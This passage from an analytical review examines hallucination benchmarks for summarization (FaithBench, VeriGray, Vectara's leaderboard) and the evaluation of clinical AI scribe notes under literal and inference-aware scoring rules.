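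Small differences in this table mean little, since each summary accounts for 1.3 percentage points. The gap between Claude and Llama-3.1-70B is more substantial, because they have the same rate of unwanted additions but Claude has 11 more hallucinated summaries when all labels are counted. All the rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary passages because Bao and colleagues chose difficult ones.

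### Checkers on the hardest cases

To test checkers, Bao and colleagues counted consistent and benign summaries as acceptable and the rest as hallucinated. Most checkers had a balanced accuracy close to 50%, the level of random guessing.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| RAGAS with GPT-4o, which checks separate claims | 62.3% |
| o1-mini, simple prompt | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 56.2% |
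| HHEM-2.1, Vectara's own checker | 55.3% |
| MiniCheck, best version | 55.2% |
| TrueTeacher | 52.9% |
| True-NLI, an entailment model | 51.0% |

The best score in the preprint was 57.65%. Some of the difficulty comes from how the summaries were chosen. When five checkers disagree about a summary, at least one of them must be wrong, so the five used for the selection could not have averaged above 80% on the disputed summaries. Three of those five, GPT-4o, TrueTeacher and True-NLI, are in the table. Checkers outside that group, such as RAGAS and MiniCheck, had no such limit, but they were still tested on summaries that had been hard for similar programs.

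The treatment of benign additions has a smaller effect. The published percentages imply 175 consistent, 74 benign, 77 questionable and 424 unwanted summaries. A checker that applied the strict rule perfectly would reject all 74 benign summaries, accepting only 175 of the 249 acceptable ones, and its balanced accuracy would be 85%. The actual checkers scored far lower, and most of them erred mainly by accepting unwanted hallucinations.

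Confusing the two standards can cause more mislabeling elsewhere. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examines labels that are meant to identify false answers but are based on whether a reference text supports them. These labels wrongly marked 52.9% of the correct answers as hallucinations, and 23.2% after the researchers removed the elaborations from those answers. Many of the supposed errors were true details that the reference text lacked.

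A judge can do much better if it sees how people have labeled other summaries of the same article. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduces FaithJudge, a prompt that includes these annotated summaries, which were written by other models. With this prompt, GPT-4o reached a balanced accuracy of 79.5% on FaithBench and o3-mini reached 84.0%. The examples probably convey a standard that the written instructions leave out. They also show the judge which errors other models made about the article, but this help is available only where people have already annotated several summaries of it.

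### Rates on Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara has since replaced its original leaderboard with a harder one, which uses more than 7,700 unpublished articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. The prompt includes the strict rule: "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." Vectara's own checker, HHEM, scores each summary between 0 and 1, and a summary scoring below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.

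In the post announcing its new leaderboard, Vectara gives Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%. CodingFleet (2026), a software vendor's blog, gives a second-hand figure of 12.0% for the newer Claude Opus 4.7, from a May 2026 snapshot.

Vectara has a commercial interest in these numbers. It runs the leaderboard, keeps the articles private, scores the summaries with its own product and ends the announcement by recommending that product. None of this makes the rates wrong, but outsiders cannot check them against the articles.

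The checker's mistakes also affect the rates. If r is the true share of hallucinated summaries, s the share of those that the checker catches and f the share of good summaries that it wrongly flags, then:

measured rate = r·s + (1 − r)·f

Suppose that 5% of a model's summaries are hallucinated, and the checker catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. The measured rate is then 13.5%, and most of the flagged summaries are fine. Measured differences between models also shrink, because they equal the true differences multiplied by the catch rate minus the false-flag rate (s − f), which is 0.7 here. For HHEM-2.1 on FaithBench, s − f was only about 0.1, so a true gap of ten points would have appeared as about one point. HHEM should do better on the leaderboard, whose articles were not chosen because checkers disagreed on them. DEV.co reports that the leaderboard uses a later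 version, HHEM-2.3.

*EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) uses a different scorer and lists hallucination rates of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 15.9% for GPT-4o and 16.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The articles also differ, so these rates cannot be combined with the HHEM figures into one ranking. Neither set of rates distinguishes correct additions, such as "2016", from invented ones, such as a made-up diagnosis.

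## VeriGray: a separate label for what needs outside knowledge

Ding and colleagues built VeriGray, a benchmark of summaries labeled sentence by sentence, to separate correct additions from invented ones. Annotators may call an addition correct only if they can cite a web page that supports it. Earlier guidelines had annotators judge whether a source supports a sentence but did not specify how much the reader already knows, a gap VeriGray is meant to fill.

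### The generic hearer

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out a widely used set of guidelines called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A sentence s is attributable to a source P if a "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". For example, if a source gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music*, a hearer need only subtract one date from the other to affirm that he was 25 when the album came out.

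In another, harder example of theirs, the source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the sentence to check says that the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge varies from person to person, and that an annotator's culture and expertise will influence the result. Ding and colleagues' complaint that AIS ignores these differences is therefore a little harsh, although AIS has no rule for them beyond an instruction not to assume anything that the text doesn't convey.

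Without a rule on outside knowledge, two people can apply the test correctly and still disagree. In one source, for example, Jack Nicklaus gets a green jacket in 1963, at a younger age than anyone before him, and his sixth in 1986. The test is whether one can say, "According to the article, Nicklaus won the Masters six times." Someone who follows golf will say yes, knowing that the Masters winner gets a green jacket, while someone who doesn't will find only six jackets in the source.

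Rashkin and colleagues nonetheless got fairly good agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69 on CNN and Daily Mail summaries. Their annotators belonged to one team in Hyderabad and trained together, so they may have shared more assumptions than a summary's readers would. Two of the researchers were stricter when they judged a sample themselves. For example, the annotators accepted an answer that named John Mayer as the founder of a charity fund, but the researchers did not. The document's sentence about the founding had only "mayer", though his full name appeared soon after.

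### The seven labels

Ding and colleagues replace the hearer with two bodies of information. D is the source, and E is knowledge of the world outside it. E leaves out knowledge of the language, such as word meanings, grammar and the way people normally use sentences, because a reader needs that to understand any document. An annotator takes each summary sentence s through these steps:

1. If s states no fact, it is *No-Fact*. "Would you like to learn more?" is an example.
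2. If D entails s, it is *Explicitly-Supported* or *Implicitly-Supported*, depending on how closely the source matches it.
3. If D alone does not entail s but D and E together do, it is *Out-Dependent*.
4. Otherwise it is *Contradicting* if the source rules it out and *Fabricated* if the source leaves it open.

If the sentence or the source has several readings that lead to different labels, the annotator keeps all of them and the sentence counts as *Ambiguous*.

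| Label | Definition | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, and D has an equivalent for every event, relation and state in s | The opening of a jet's "black box" took place in Moscow on Friday; F-16s shot the jet down on 24 November | The same facts in one sentence |
| Implicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, but some part of s has no such equivalent | Eugene gets the 2021 athletics World Championships; Osaka "also" got the 2007 event without bidding | This is not the first award without bidding |
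| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | José Aldo makes his eighth title defence, against Conor McGregor | This is McGregor's eighth defence |
| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and D ∪ E ⊭ s | Five holes-in-one in a day equal a record; Camilo Villegas hit two of them | Villegas tied the record with his two |
| Out-Dependent | D ⊭ s, but D ∪ E ⊨ s | Nicklaus has six green jackets | Nicklaus won the Masters six times |
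| Ambiguous | Different readings give different labels | Turkey insists that a jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace" | Turkey claims the jet ignored warnings to leave Syrian airspace |

A "Fabricated" error can be intrinsic rather than extrinsic. In the Villegas example, the summary takes a record from the source but attaches it to the wrong feat, which Maynez and colleagues would call an intrinsic hallucination.

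### Relabeling FaithBench

Ding and colleagues took their documents from FaithBench but discarded its labels. They argue that annotators cannot apply "benign" or "questionable" consistently, because "benign" depends on what a reader would welcome and "questionable" depends on who is asked.

Their best example is a summary that refers to the "2014 Man Booker Prize shortlist", where the source mentions the prize's 46th year but not the date. All the FaithBench annotators labeled the sentence consistent, but Ding and colleagues label it Out-Dependent because checking it requires looking up which year was the 46th. The added year is the same kind of detail as "2016" in the London election summary, which would also be Out-Dependent. The FaithBench annotators may have known the year, or may not have noticed that the source doesn't give it.

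Two other corrections are less convincing. One source reports that "another explosion" hit a chemical plant in July 2013, and the summary calls this the plant's last explosion. Ding and colleagues label the sentence Out-Dependent because a reader needs outside knowledge to tell whether it was the most recent. But under their own definition, a sentence is Out-Dependent only if outside knowledge shows that it is true, and Fabricated if outside knowledge contradicts it or doesn't settle the question.

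The other is the sentence about Syrian airspace. FaithBench's annotators all called it unwanted, while Ding and colleagues call it Ambiguous because "its" has more than one possible meaning. The FaithBench label looks better. Although the grammar allows more than one reading, a country normally warns aircraft to leave its own airspace, and most readers would take "its" to mean Turkey's.

Ding and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate errors and did not measure how often FaithBench's labels were wrong.

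### Who labeled the sentences

VeriGray excludes documents that contradict themselves or are less than twice as long as their summaries. It keeps FaithBench's existing summaries of the rest and adds new ones by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, for a total of 412 summaries and 2,044 sentences.

Two graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI labeled the sentences, using a tool that highlighted the parts of the source most relevant to each one. They searched the web for outside knowledge and saved the pages they used, so anyone who doubts an Out-Dependent label can read the evidence for it. This is an advantage over most earlier benchmarks. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* also let annotators consult outside evidence but kept no systematic record of how often they did.

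Ding and colleagues do not report how often the two annotators agreed. They write that both evaluated every sentence, but they describe the second as reviewing existing labels. A reviewer who sees the first label is likely to accept it in doubtful cases, so even high agreement would have shown little. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* had a second annotator label 300 of its 900 items independently, and a similar sample would have been enough here. Without one, readers cannot check the main claim for the new definitions, that they produce more consistent labels than FaithBench's.

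As an automatic check, five language models also judged the sentences, and the annotators reviewed every label that any model disagreed with. This check skipped sentences already labeled Out-Dependent or Ambiguous, the two categories that the scheme introduces to handle doubt. Some errors still got through, and Ding and colleagues thank an outside reader, Zhong Yang, for correcting dozens of them. According to a note on the December 2025 revision, the results changed because the labels had changed.

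### What the models added

| Label | Share of all sentences |
|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | 61% |
| Implicitly-Supported | 13% |
| Fabricated | 12% |
| Out-Dependent | 9% |
| Contradicting | about 3% |
| Ambiguous | under 1% |

The models added the 9% despite being instructed to use only the passage. Excluding the few Ambiguous sentences, Out-Dependent sentences make up about 43% of those that the source neither supports nor contradicts. That is not far from the McGill team's finding that about half of the entities BART added were true, although that team counted names and dates rather than sentences.

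Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest share of unfaithful sentences (Fabricated or Contradicting) at 3%, compared with 6% for GPT-5 and 32% for Qwen3-8B. The ranking at the top is uncertain. If FaithBench's ten models and the three new ones contributed about equally, each wrote roughly 157 sentences, and the difference between 3% and 6% is only four or five sentences. Qwen3-8B's rate is too high for chance to explain.

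GPT-5's 6% also leaves out the 16% of its sentences that were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous, a share that only DeepSeek-V3 matched. Around a fifth of GPT-5's sentences would fail under a rule that allows nothing from outside the source. All these rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary documents, because FaithBench's passages are unusually difficult.

### What the checkers missed

Ding and colleagues first tested checkers on the clear cases alone. They removed the Out-Dependent, Ambiguous and No-Fact sentences and grouped the rest as faithful or unfaithful.

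| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Unfaithful sentences caught | Flagged sentences that were unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with retrieval | 83.6% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3% | 64.7% | 68.1% |
| Lynx 70B, trained to detect hallucinations | 66.1% | 38.7% | 54.2% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 60.8% | 25.7% | 55.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.4% | 21.3% | 90.1% |
| InFusE, an entailment checker | 46.8% | 38.0% | 14.4% |

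With retrieval, GPT-5 received each sentence along with the three most relevant snippets from a collection of web pages. The percentages imply 300 unfaithful sentences. Retrieval helped GPT-5 catch only three more of them (216 instead of 213), but it reduced false alarms from about 92 to about 72.

GPT-5's scores may be somewhat inflated, for two reasons. It was one of the five models whose disagreements with the labels led annotators to review them, so some labels may have changed to match its output. The retrieval collection also consisted of the pages that annotators had saved as evidence for Out-Dependent sentences, which made checking easier than it would be with a search of the open web.

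Assigning the exact label was harder. Every model that Ding and colleagues prompted to do this missed most Ambiguous and Out-Dependent sentences. With retrieval, GPT-5 was more often right when it labeled a sentence Out-Dependent, but it did not find more such sentences, and it usually labeled the ones it missed as supported by the source. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models fail to detect when they are using their own knowledge. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that models have trouble with true information that is missing from the source, because it matches their own knowledge. The prompts Ding and colleagues used may also have contributed to the errors. The instructions gave the number of options as five but listed seven, with definitions that differ slightly from those the annotators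 used.

To use the labels without requiring exact answers, Ding and colleagues also ranked them from least to most faithful, with Out-Dependent just below Implicitly-Supported. They then took every pair of sentences with different labels and calculated a *ranking loss*:

L = (W + ½T) / N

N is the number of pairs, W the number that the checker puts in the wrong order, and T the number that it ties. GPT-5 with retrieval had the lowest loss, 31.9%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of that loss was unavoidable because each checker's answer counted only as faithful or unfaithful, which forced ties. The label shares imply that even a checker that made this choice correctly every time would have a loss of about 17%.

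GPT-5 with retrieval labeled over 60% of the sentences Explicitly-Supported, and fewer than 4% of those were hallucinated. An editor could accept that risk and check only the rest by hand.

### Testing the definitions

The definitions work only if D and E never conflict, but some sources contain errors. A summary of the vaccine passage that corrects "DNA" to "RNA" contradicts the source but agrees with outside knowledge, so it fits the definitions of both Contradicting and Out-Dependent. Its label depends on whether the annotator first checks for a contradiction or looks up the fact. The problem is worse in formal logic, because contradictory premises entail every sentence, including the false claim that the vaccine takes three doses, though no annotator would reason that way.

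Sources also go out of date. The article about Eugene gives 2021 as the year of the championships, but the pandemic later delayed them until 2022. The definitions do not specify whether E is what people knew when the article appeared or what they know now.

The distinction between knowledge of language and knowledge of the world is no sharper than the one it replaces. "Dogs are animals" is presumably part of what "dog" means. But sports reporters use "green jacket" almost as a synonym for a Masters title. A reader who learned the phrase that way could say that the source entails the six wins, which would make the benchmark's best-known example Implicitly-Supported.

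Entailment is also a very demanding standard. Greg and Betsy's chat makes it likely that Johnny is "their son" but does not establish it, and no outside source can settle the question. VeriGray has no separate label for likely inferences, so the phrase is Fabricated, as an invented diagnosis would be. AIS could in principle accept the phrase, because the evaluator chooses how confident a hearer must be. The PASCAL organizers told annotators to accept very probable inferences.

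Yet the annotators relax the standard for quotations. If the source quotes a named person, they allow the summary to state what that person said as fact. For example, if a report quotes a named official blaming a fire on faulty wiring, a summary could say that faulty wiring caused the fire and still count as faithful, even though the report does not entail it.

The Out-Dependent label marks a sentence that a reader needs outside knowledge to confirm, but it doesn't show whether the reader wants the sentence there. The title and first name that BART added to "Mr Juncker" would get the same label as a true but irrelevant remark about his schooling. FaithBench's "benign" label is meant to capture this difference, but it relies on opinion. A benchmark could record both whether an addition needs outside evidence, which one can document, and whether it is useful, which would require asking several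 readers.

### Doubtful labels in older benchmarks

Much of the case for a separate category comes from *Verifying the Verifiers*, in which Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for bad labels in 14 existing benchmarks. These benchmarks test whether a document supports a statement, and some of the statements come from summaries. From a sample of 1,749 items, the team selected those where at least one of four language models disagreed with the human label and three further checks by a model found nothing wrong with the disagreeing model's reasoning. That left 344 items for people to inspect.

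Two annotators read each model's argument and recorded whether it was correct and whether any point was debatable. They initially agreed in only 52.4% of cases. After rechecking the disagreements, the team classified 159 items as ambiguous, 117 as mislabeled and 68 as mistakes by the model.

| Main source of ambiguity | Share of the 159 |
|---|---|
| The document is incomplete or indirect | 37.7% |
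| The wording has several meanings | 29.6% |
| The reader needs outside knowledge | 20.1% |
| The numbers are rounded | 10.1% |
| Other | 2.5% |

One football example depends on knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" both mean Manchester United. Seo and colleagues classified it under outside knowledge, but later noticed that the incomplete document was also a cause. They classify an added full name under incomplete documents, although it would usually be Out-Dependent in VeriGray. VeriGray's category is therefore broader than the 20.1% suggests.

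Ambiguous and mislabeled items together make up about 16% of the sample. Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the original benchmarks, because they had already discarded about 42% of the statements as too vague to verify and had balanced the labels.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking of checkers. MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. On the ambiguous items alone, o1's F1 score was only 9.4, below that of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B (13.5) and MiniCheck (30.9). The selection explains much of this, because an item could enter the ambiguous set only if a language model had disagreed with its label, so other language models were likely to disagree too. Seo and colleagues suspect a different cause, that the benchmarks treat doubtful cases differently. The selection may also have favoured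 language models over MiniCheck in the cleaned set. Seo and colleagues excluded the four models that had done the selecting from their ranking, a precaution that Ding and colleagues did not take with GPT-5.

The VeriGray results also show how easily a change of prompt can alter what a model accepts. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o accepted 91% of the items that needed outside knowledge, and o1 accepted 84%. With a prompt that included nine worked examples, the figures fell to 66% and 53%. The examples may not explain the whole drop, because the second prompt also told the models to use only the document, while the first allowed anything the document "strongly implied". Neither set of verdicts is more correct, because the items have no agreed answer.

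### What benchmarks did in 2026

*LongNovel* (2026), a later benchmark of summaries of novels, used only claims that annotators could easily cross-check, which filtered out ambiguous and subjective ones. Its two annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.82 to 1.00, depending on the type of error. Much of that agreement must come from the filtering, as it did in the PASCAL benchmark. *TriQua* (2026) tests newer models on the items that Seo and colleagues judged clear. The best F1 it reports for its two Qwen3.5 models is 87.6, close to the 88.7 that o1 reached with worked examples. Neither benchmark measures how a checker treats an addition like "won the Masters".

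*Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) keeps the doubtful material and labels its answers twice, once for whether the retrieved text supports them and once for whether they are true. Separate labels avoid the problem with "RNA", which can be marked as both unsupported and true.

Others apply strict rules. Zhang and colleagues told their judges to reject unsupported inferences and to label a sentence unfaithful when in doubt. The prompt in *AgenticSum* (2026), a system for summarizing clinical documents, is stricter and allows only what the document states explicitly, so even an Implicitly-Supported sentence would fail.

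A checker's score therefore depends partly on the benchmark's labeling rules. *Mycelium* (2026) formally defines a score as a property of a checker and a benchmark together. Accepting "won the Masters" is an error under Zhang and colleagues' rule, allowed under FaithBench's, and not penalized in VeriGray's main test, which leaves such sentences out.

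## Clinical notes: when an inference is expected

After a consultation, a doctor writes a note for the patient's medical record. Many doctors now use an *AI scribe*, a program that listens to the conversation and drafts the note. A common format is the *SOAP note*, named after its four parts:

- *Subjective*: what the patient reports, such as symptoms and past illnesses.
- *Objective*: what the doctor observes or measures.
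- *Assessment*: the doctor's interpretation, including any likely diagnosis.
- *Plan*: tests, treatment and follow-up.

A doctor may order tests for a disease without naming it to the patient. Colleagues who read the note later need to know what the doctor suspected to make sense of the tests and prescriptions. An assessment that names the unspoken condition can therefore be better than one limited to the words of the conversation. The summary's purpose is a stronger reason for adding information here than it was for news, because a note without an assessment lacks one of its four parts, whereas a reader can understand the London election story without "2016".

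### The same notes under two rules

Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, argue that the usual checks for hallucination penalize competent notes. They work in the research group at Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software. They collected 100 anonymized transcripts from cardiology, dermatology, family medicine and other specialties, and had an unnamed language model write a SOAP note for each. A language-model judge then scored the notes under two sets of rules.

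The literal rules count any claim as a hallucination unless somebody in the conversation directly stated it. Under the inference-aware rules, the judge handles each claim as follows:

1. It looks for the claim anywhere in the transcript's facts, including as a synonym or paraphrase. If it finds one, it accepts the claim.
2. Otherwise it asks whether the claim is a reasonable inference, a standard clinical summary or a more technical term for something stated. If so, it accepts the claim.
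3. It labels whatever is left a hallucination and gives a reason.

The second judge also receives entries from medical reference works, including SNOMED CT (a catalogue of clinical terms) and ICD-10 (a classification of diseases). It must still reject some claims, including a drug or dose with no equivalent in the transcript, a test nobody mentioned, and anything that contradicts the conversation.

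The average hallucination rate was 35.2% under the literal rules and 9.1% under the inference-aware rules. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%. Vachhani and colleagues conclude that most of the hallucinations flagged under the literal rules resulted from the scoring rather than from errors in the notes.

That is probably right about this literal judge, but the judge is a poor stand-in for strict scoring. For one sample consultation, Vachhani and colleagues list ten claims that only the literal judge rejected. Five just restate the source in other terms, such as "nausea without emesis" for a patient who reported nausea but no vomiting, or "lisinopril" for Zestril, a brand name of the same drug. An entailment test would accept "without emesis", because emesis means vomiting. The drop from 35.2% to 9.1% therefore comes from accepting both synonyms and inferences, and the reference works may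 account for some of it too.

The match with the human annotators is also weaker evidence than it looks. Vachhani and colleagues describe the annotators as trained clinicians but don't report how many there were, what instructions they had or how often they agreed. They thank one doctor for verifying the notes by hand. They also compare only the averages, so we can't tell whether the clinicians and the judge accepted the same inferences. Suppose the notes contained 1,000 claims, of which the judge flagged 91 and the clinicians 104. If the two had flagged claims independently, they would have flagged only nine or ten of the same ones, but still agreed on about 82% of all claims, with a kappa of zero.

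### One stomach complaint, three additions

In the sample consultation, a man has had burning pain in his upper stomach for three weeks, mostly after eating. He has taken ibuprofen almost every day for six months. His abdomen is tender when the doctor presses on it. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach lining and orders a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers, but never tells him what he has.

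The first two additions below come from the published note. The third is invented, on the assumption that nobody measured the patient's pulse or blood pressure.

| Addition | What would warrant it | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pain "radiates retrosternally" (behind the breastbone) | The meaning of the words: the patient says the burning "goes up into my chest" | Pain there can also come from the heart, so a wrong location could mislead the next doctor |
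| "Peptic ulcer disease" | The symptoms, the ibuprofen and the doctor's orders warrant "suspected"; a firm diagnosis needs test results or the doctor's word | The patient gets treatment for an ulcer while the real cause goes undiagnosed |
| "Vital signs normal" | Only a measurement | A fast pulse or low blood pressure from a bleeding ulcer could go unnoticed |

The medical term needs only a dictionary, although "chest" is slightly broader than "behind the breastbone".

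The diagnosis is harder to judge because it goes into the record under the doctor's name. A reader will take it to mean both that the patient has an ulcer and that this doctor thinks so. Medical knowledge helps assess the first claim. The best evidence for the second is what the doctor did, since someone who tests for *H. pylori* and stops ibuprofen is very likely thinking of an ulcer. Neither claim is certain, and under VeriGray's definitions the diagnosis would be Fabricated, because outside knowledge does not settle it. That seems too harsh for a well-supported suspicion. But the note gives "peptic ulcer disease" without qualification, even though the doctor has just told the patient that they need to do some tests. "Suspected peptic ulcer" would have served the note's purpose just as well.

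Medical knowledge cannot justify the third addition. A textbook can establish that a patient with these symptoms usually has a normal pulse, but not that anyone took this patient's pulse. The inference-aware rules account for this by rejecting tests that nobody mentioned, but the judge still came close to making the mistake when it accepted the note's description of the patient as "Alert, in no acute distress". Vachhani and colleagues explain that this is a standard phrase for a walking patient with normal vital signs. The phrase may well be true, since the man holds a coherent conversation, but the explanation relies on normal vital signs, which are themselves an addition because the transcript contains none.

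The judge also accepted a line in the plan about considering a referral to a stomach specialist if the symptoms persist, although the doctor never proposed this. Vachhani and colleagues defend it as standard care, but a guideline doesn't show what this doctor decided. The same sentence of the note mentions an upper endoscopy, a camera examination of the stomach, which nobody discussed. The endoscopy would be acceptable under one rule because it is standard care, but unacceptable under another because it is an unmentioned procedure.

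The note also contains details that the transcript doesn't support. It gives the patient's age as 54 and records a "15 pack-year" smoking history, which would mean a pack a day for 15 years. He said only that he had smoked for about 15 years. The age could have come from his chart, but the model was supposed to work from the conversation. The published comparison of the two judges covers neither detail. It lists two fabrications that both judges caught, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, but neither is in the printed note.

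Vachhani and colleagues cite such cases as proof that the second judge is no more tolerant of real fabrications, but both are easy to reject. Their five-tier scheme has the same gap. It places reasonable inferences in tier 3 and claims with no basis in tier 4. Its example of tier 4 is a family history of diabetes in a patient who has denied any family history. A detail with some basis but not enough, like the pack-years, fits neither tier.

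### Strict counting by doctors

Strict scoring does not always produce a rate as high as 35%. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check notes that GPT-4 had drafted from practice consultations. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which has its own note-writing product. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, each on 25 consultations, producing 450 notes. Two doctors compared every sentence of a note with the transcript and labeled it a hallucination if the transcript contained no evidence for it. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

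Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination:

| Type | Meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Information without evidence in the transcript | 82 |
| Negation | The note denies a clinically relevant fact | 56 |
| Contextual | The note mixes unrelated topics | 33 |
| Causality | The note supplies a cause that nobody stated | 20 |

The causality label shows how this standard differs from the inference-aware one. Vachhani and colleagues accept "Peptic Ulcer Disease (NSAID induced)", which attributes the ulcer to ibuprofen and similar drugs. The doctor in the transcript implies this connection by stopping the ibuprofen but never states it, so Asgari and colleagues would probably count it as a hallucination.

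They called a hallucination major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and 84 of the 191 (44%) were. Only 17% of omissions were major, though omissions were more common overall. Major hallucinations appeared most often in the plan, which other staff may act on directly. Asgari and colleagues then graded the possible harm on a scale adapted from medical device safety. These are the grades for a single patient:

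| Grade | Possible harm to one patient |
|---|---|
| Minor | Minor injury with quick recovery, or slight upset |
| Significant | Minor injury with slow recovery, or significant psychological trauma |
| Considerable | Severe injury with quick recovery, or severe psychological trauma |
| Major | Death or permanent, life-changing incapacity |

A harm is graded one level higher when it affects several patients instead of one. The top grade, catastrophic, is for multiple deaths or permanent incapacities. The final risk rating combines the harm's grade with how often the error occurs.

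The 1.47% rate is far below 35.2%, but it is a share of sentences, and notes averaged 29 sentences each. The 191 hallucinations amount to about two for every five notes, and the major ones to nearly one for every five notes. The prompts also told GPT-4 to leave out anything the transcript did not explicitly mention, and at least one of them told it not to supply causes, so the notes contained fewer inferences for a strict reviewer to reject. The study does show that doctors can apply a strict rule without objecting to every medical synonym.

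The rate also combines results from good and bad procedures. An experiment in which the model first broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from them produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the total, while one of the best experiments had only three. *When Reasoning Hurts* (2026), a test of three newer models on SOAP notes, similarly finds that built-in reasoning does not reliably improve the notes, even though they require inferences, and can make them substantially worse.

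Asgari and colleagues also had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcript. The clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's, but fewer omissions. The researchers do not report how many of the clinicians' additions were sensible inferences.

### Scribes in use

A doctor who was in the room knows whether an examination took place and what diagnosis came to mind, while a reviewer with only a transcript has to guess. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians in July and August 2024 rated 356 drafts that a commercial AI scribe had written of their own consultations.

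Their definition of a hallucination covered only information that was both undiscussed and inaccurate, so it excluded a correct diagnosis that nobody had voiced. They found hallucinations in 41 notes (11.5%) and graded the risk from 0 to 5. Nine notes (2.5%) were graded 4 or 5, meaning potentially serious or imminent harm. Advice on substance abuse that the physician had never given got a 0, an unsupported history of osteoporosis a 3, and a false statement that the patient had diabetes a 4. The physicians were volunteers and worked from memory, usually within hours of the visit, so they could easily have missed small additions.

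In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that sells evaluation tools, tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with a real patient. A language model searched the 565 notes for possible errors, including omissions. Two other models then tried to refute each one, and a third decided when they disagreed. At least one error remained in 31.3% of the notes.

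Two of the three scribes reported physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. In one call the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not, yet the note still included an examination section describing the rash. Fox and colleagues found 42 such entries, about 13 of them distinct errors, from ten consultations. These are real cases of the third addition in the stomach example. A later reader would mistake the patient's description for a doctor's observation.

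In another, potentially more dangerous error, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. Fox and colleagues point out that this could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack. The error is harder to notice because an aspirin allergy is plausible.

One of the scribes had the opposite problem and repeatedly left out diagnoses the clinician had stated. In one case the clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the advice but not the diagnosis. A check only for unsupported content would pass this note, even though the note omits the reason for the advice.

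The studies' rates measure different things:

| Study and rule | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vachhani and colleagues, literal | Claims not directly stated | 35.2% |
| Vachhani and colleagues, inference-aware | Claims neither stated nor reasonably inferable | 9.1% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences without evidence in the transcript | 1.47% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Notes with undiscussed, inaccurate content | 11.5% |
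| Fox and colleagues | Notes with any error that survived refutation | 31.3% |

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Definitions of hallucination vary so much that this range shows little about which systems are safer.

### How much a judge can excuse

Fox and colleagues measured how much the reviewer's instructions alone can change the number of errors counted. They gave the same model 1,295 of the possible errors twice, with the same evidence each time. The model upheld 9.3% of them when told to dismiss an error if the note was at all defensible, and 79.0% when told to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing. Not all of this difference concerns inference, since the first instruction also excused trivial matters and conventions of note-writing. But "defensible" and "medically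 reasonable" are similar tests, and a knowledgeable model can find a way to defend many of the possible errors.

Fox and colleagues showed two clinicians 13 errors that the models had rated important but dismissed, mixed in with errors that had been upheld. The clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine. This is a reason for caution about inference-aware scoring, which assumes that clinicians accept what a literal judge rejects. The evidence is limited because the clinicians endorsed 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have tended to agree with any alleged error, and because one of them co-wrote the study.

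Clinicians do not provide a settled standard either. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were genuine. Their agreement was only 0.24 on a kappa-like scale. Trained clinicians may therefore differ a good deal in what they would infer from a note.

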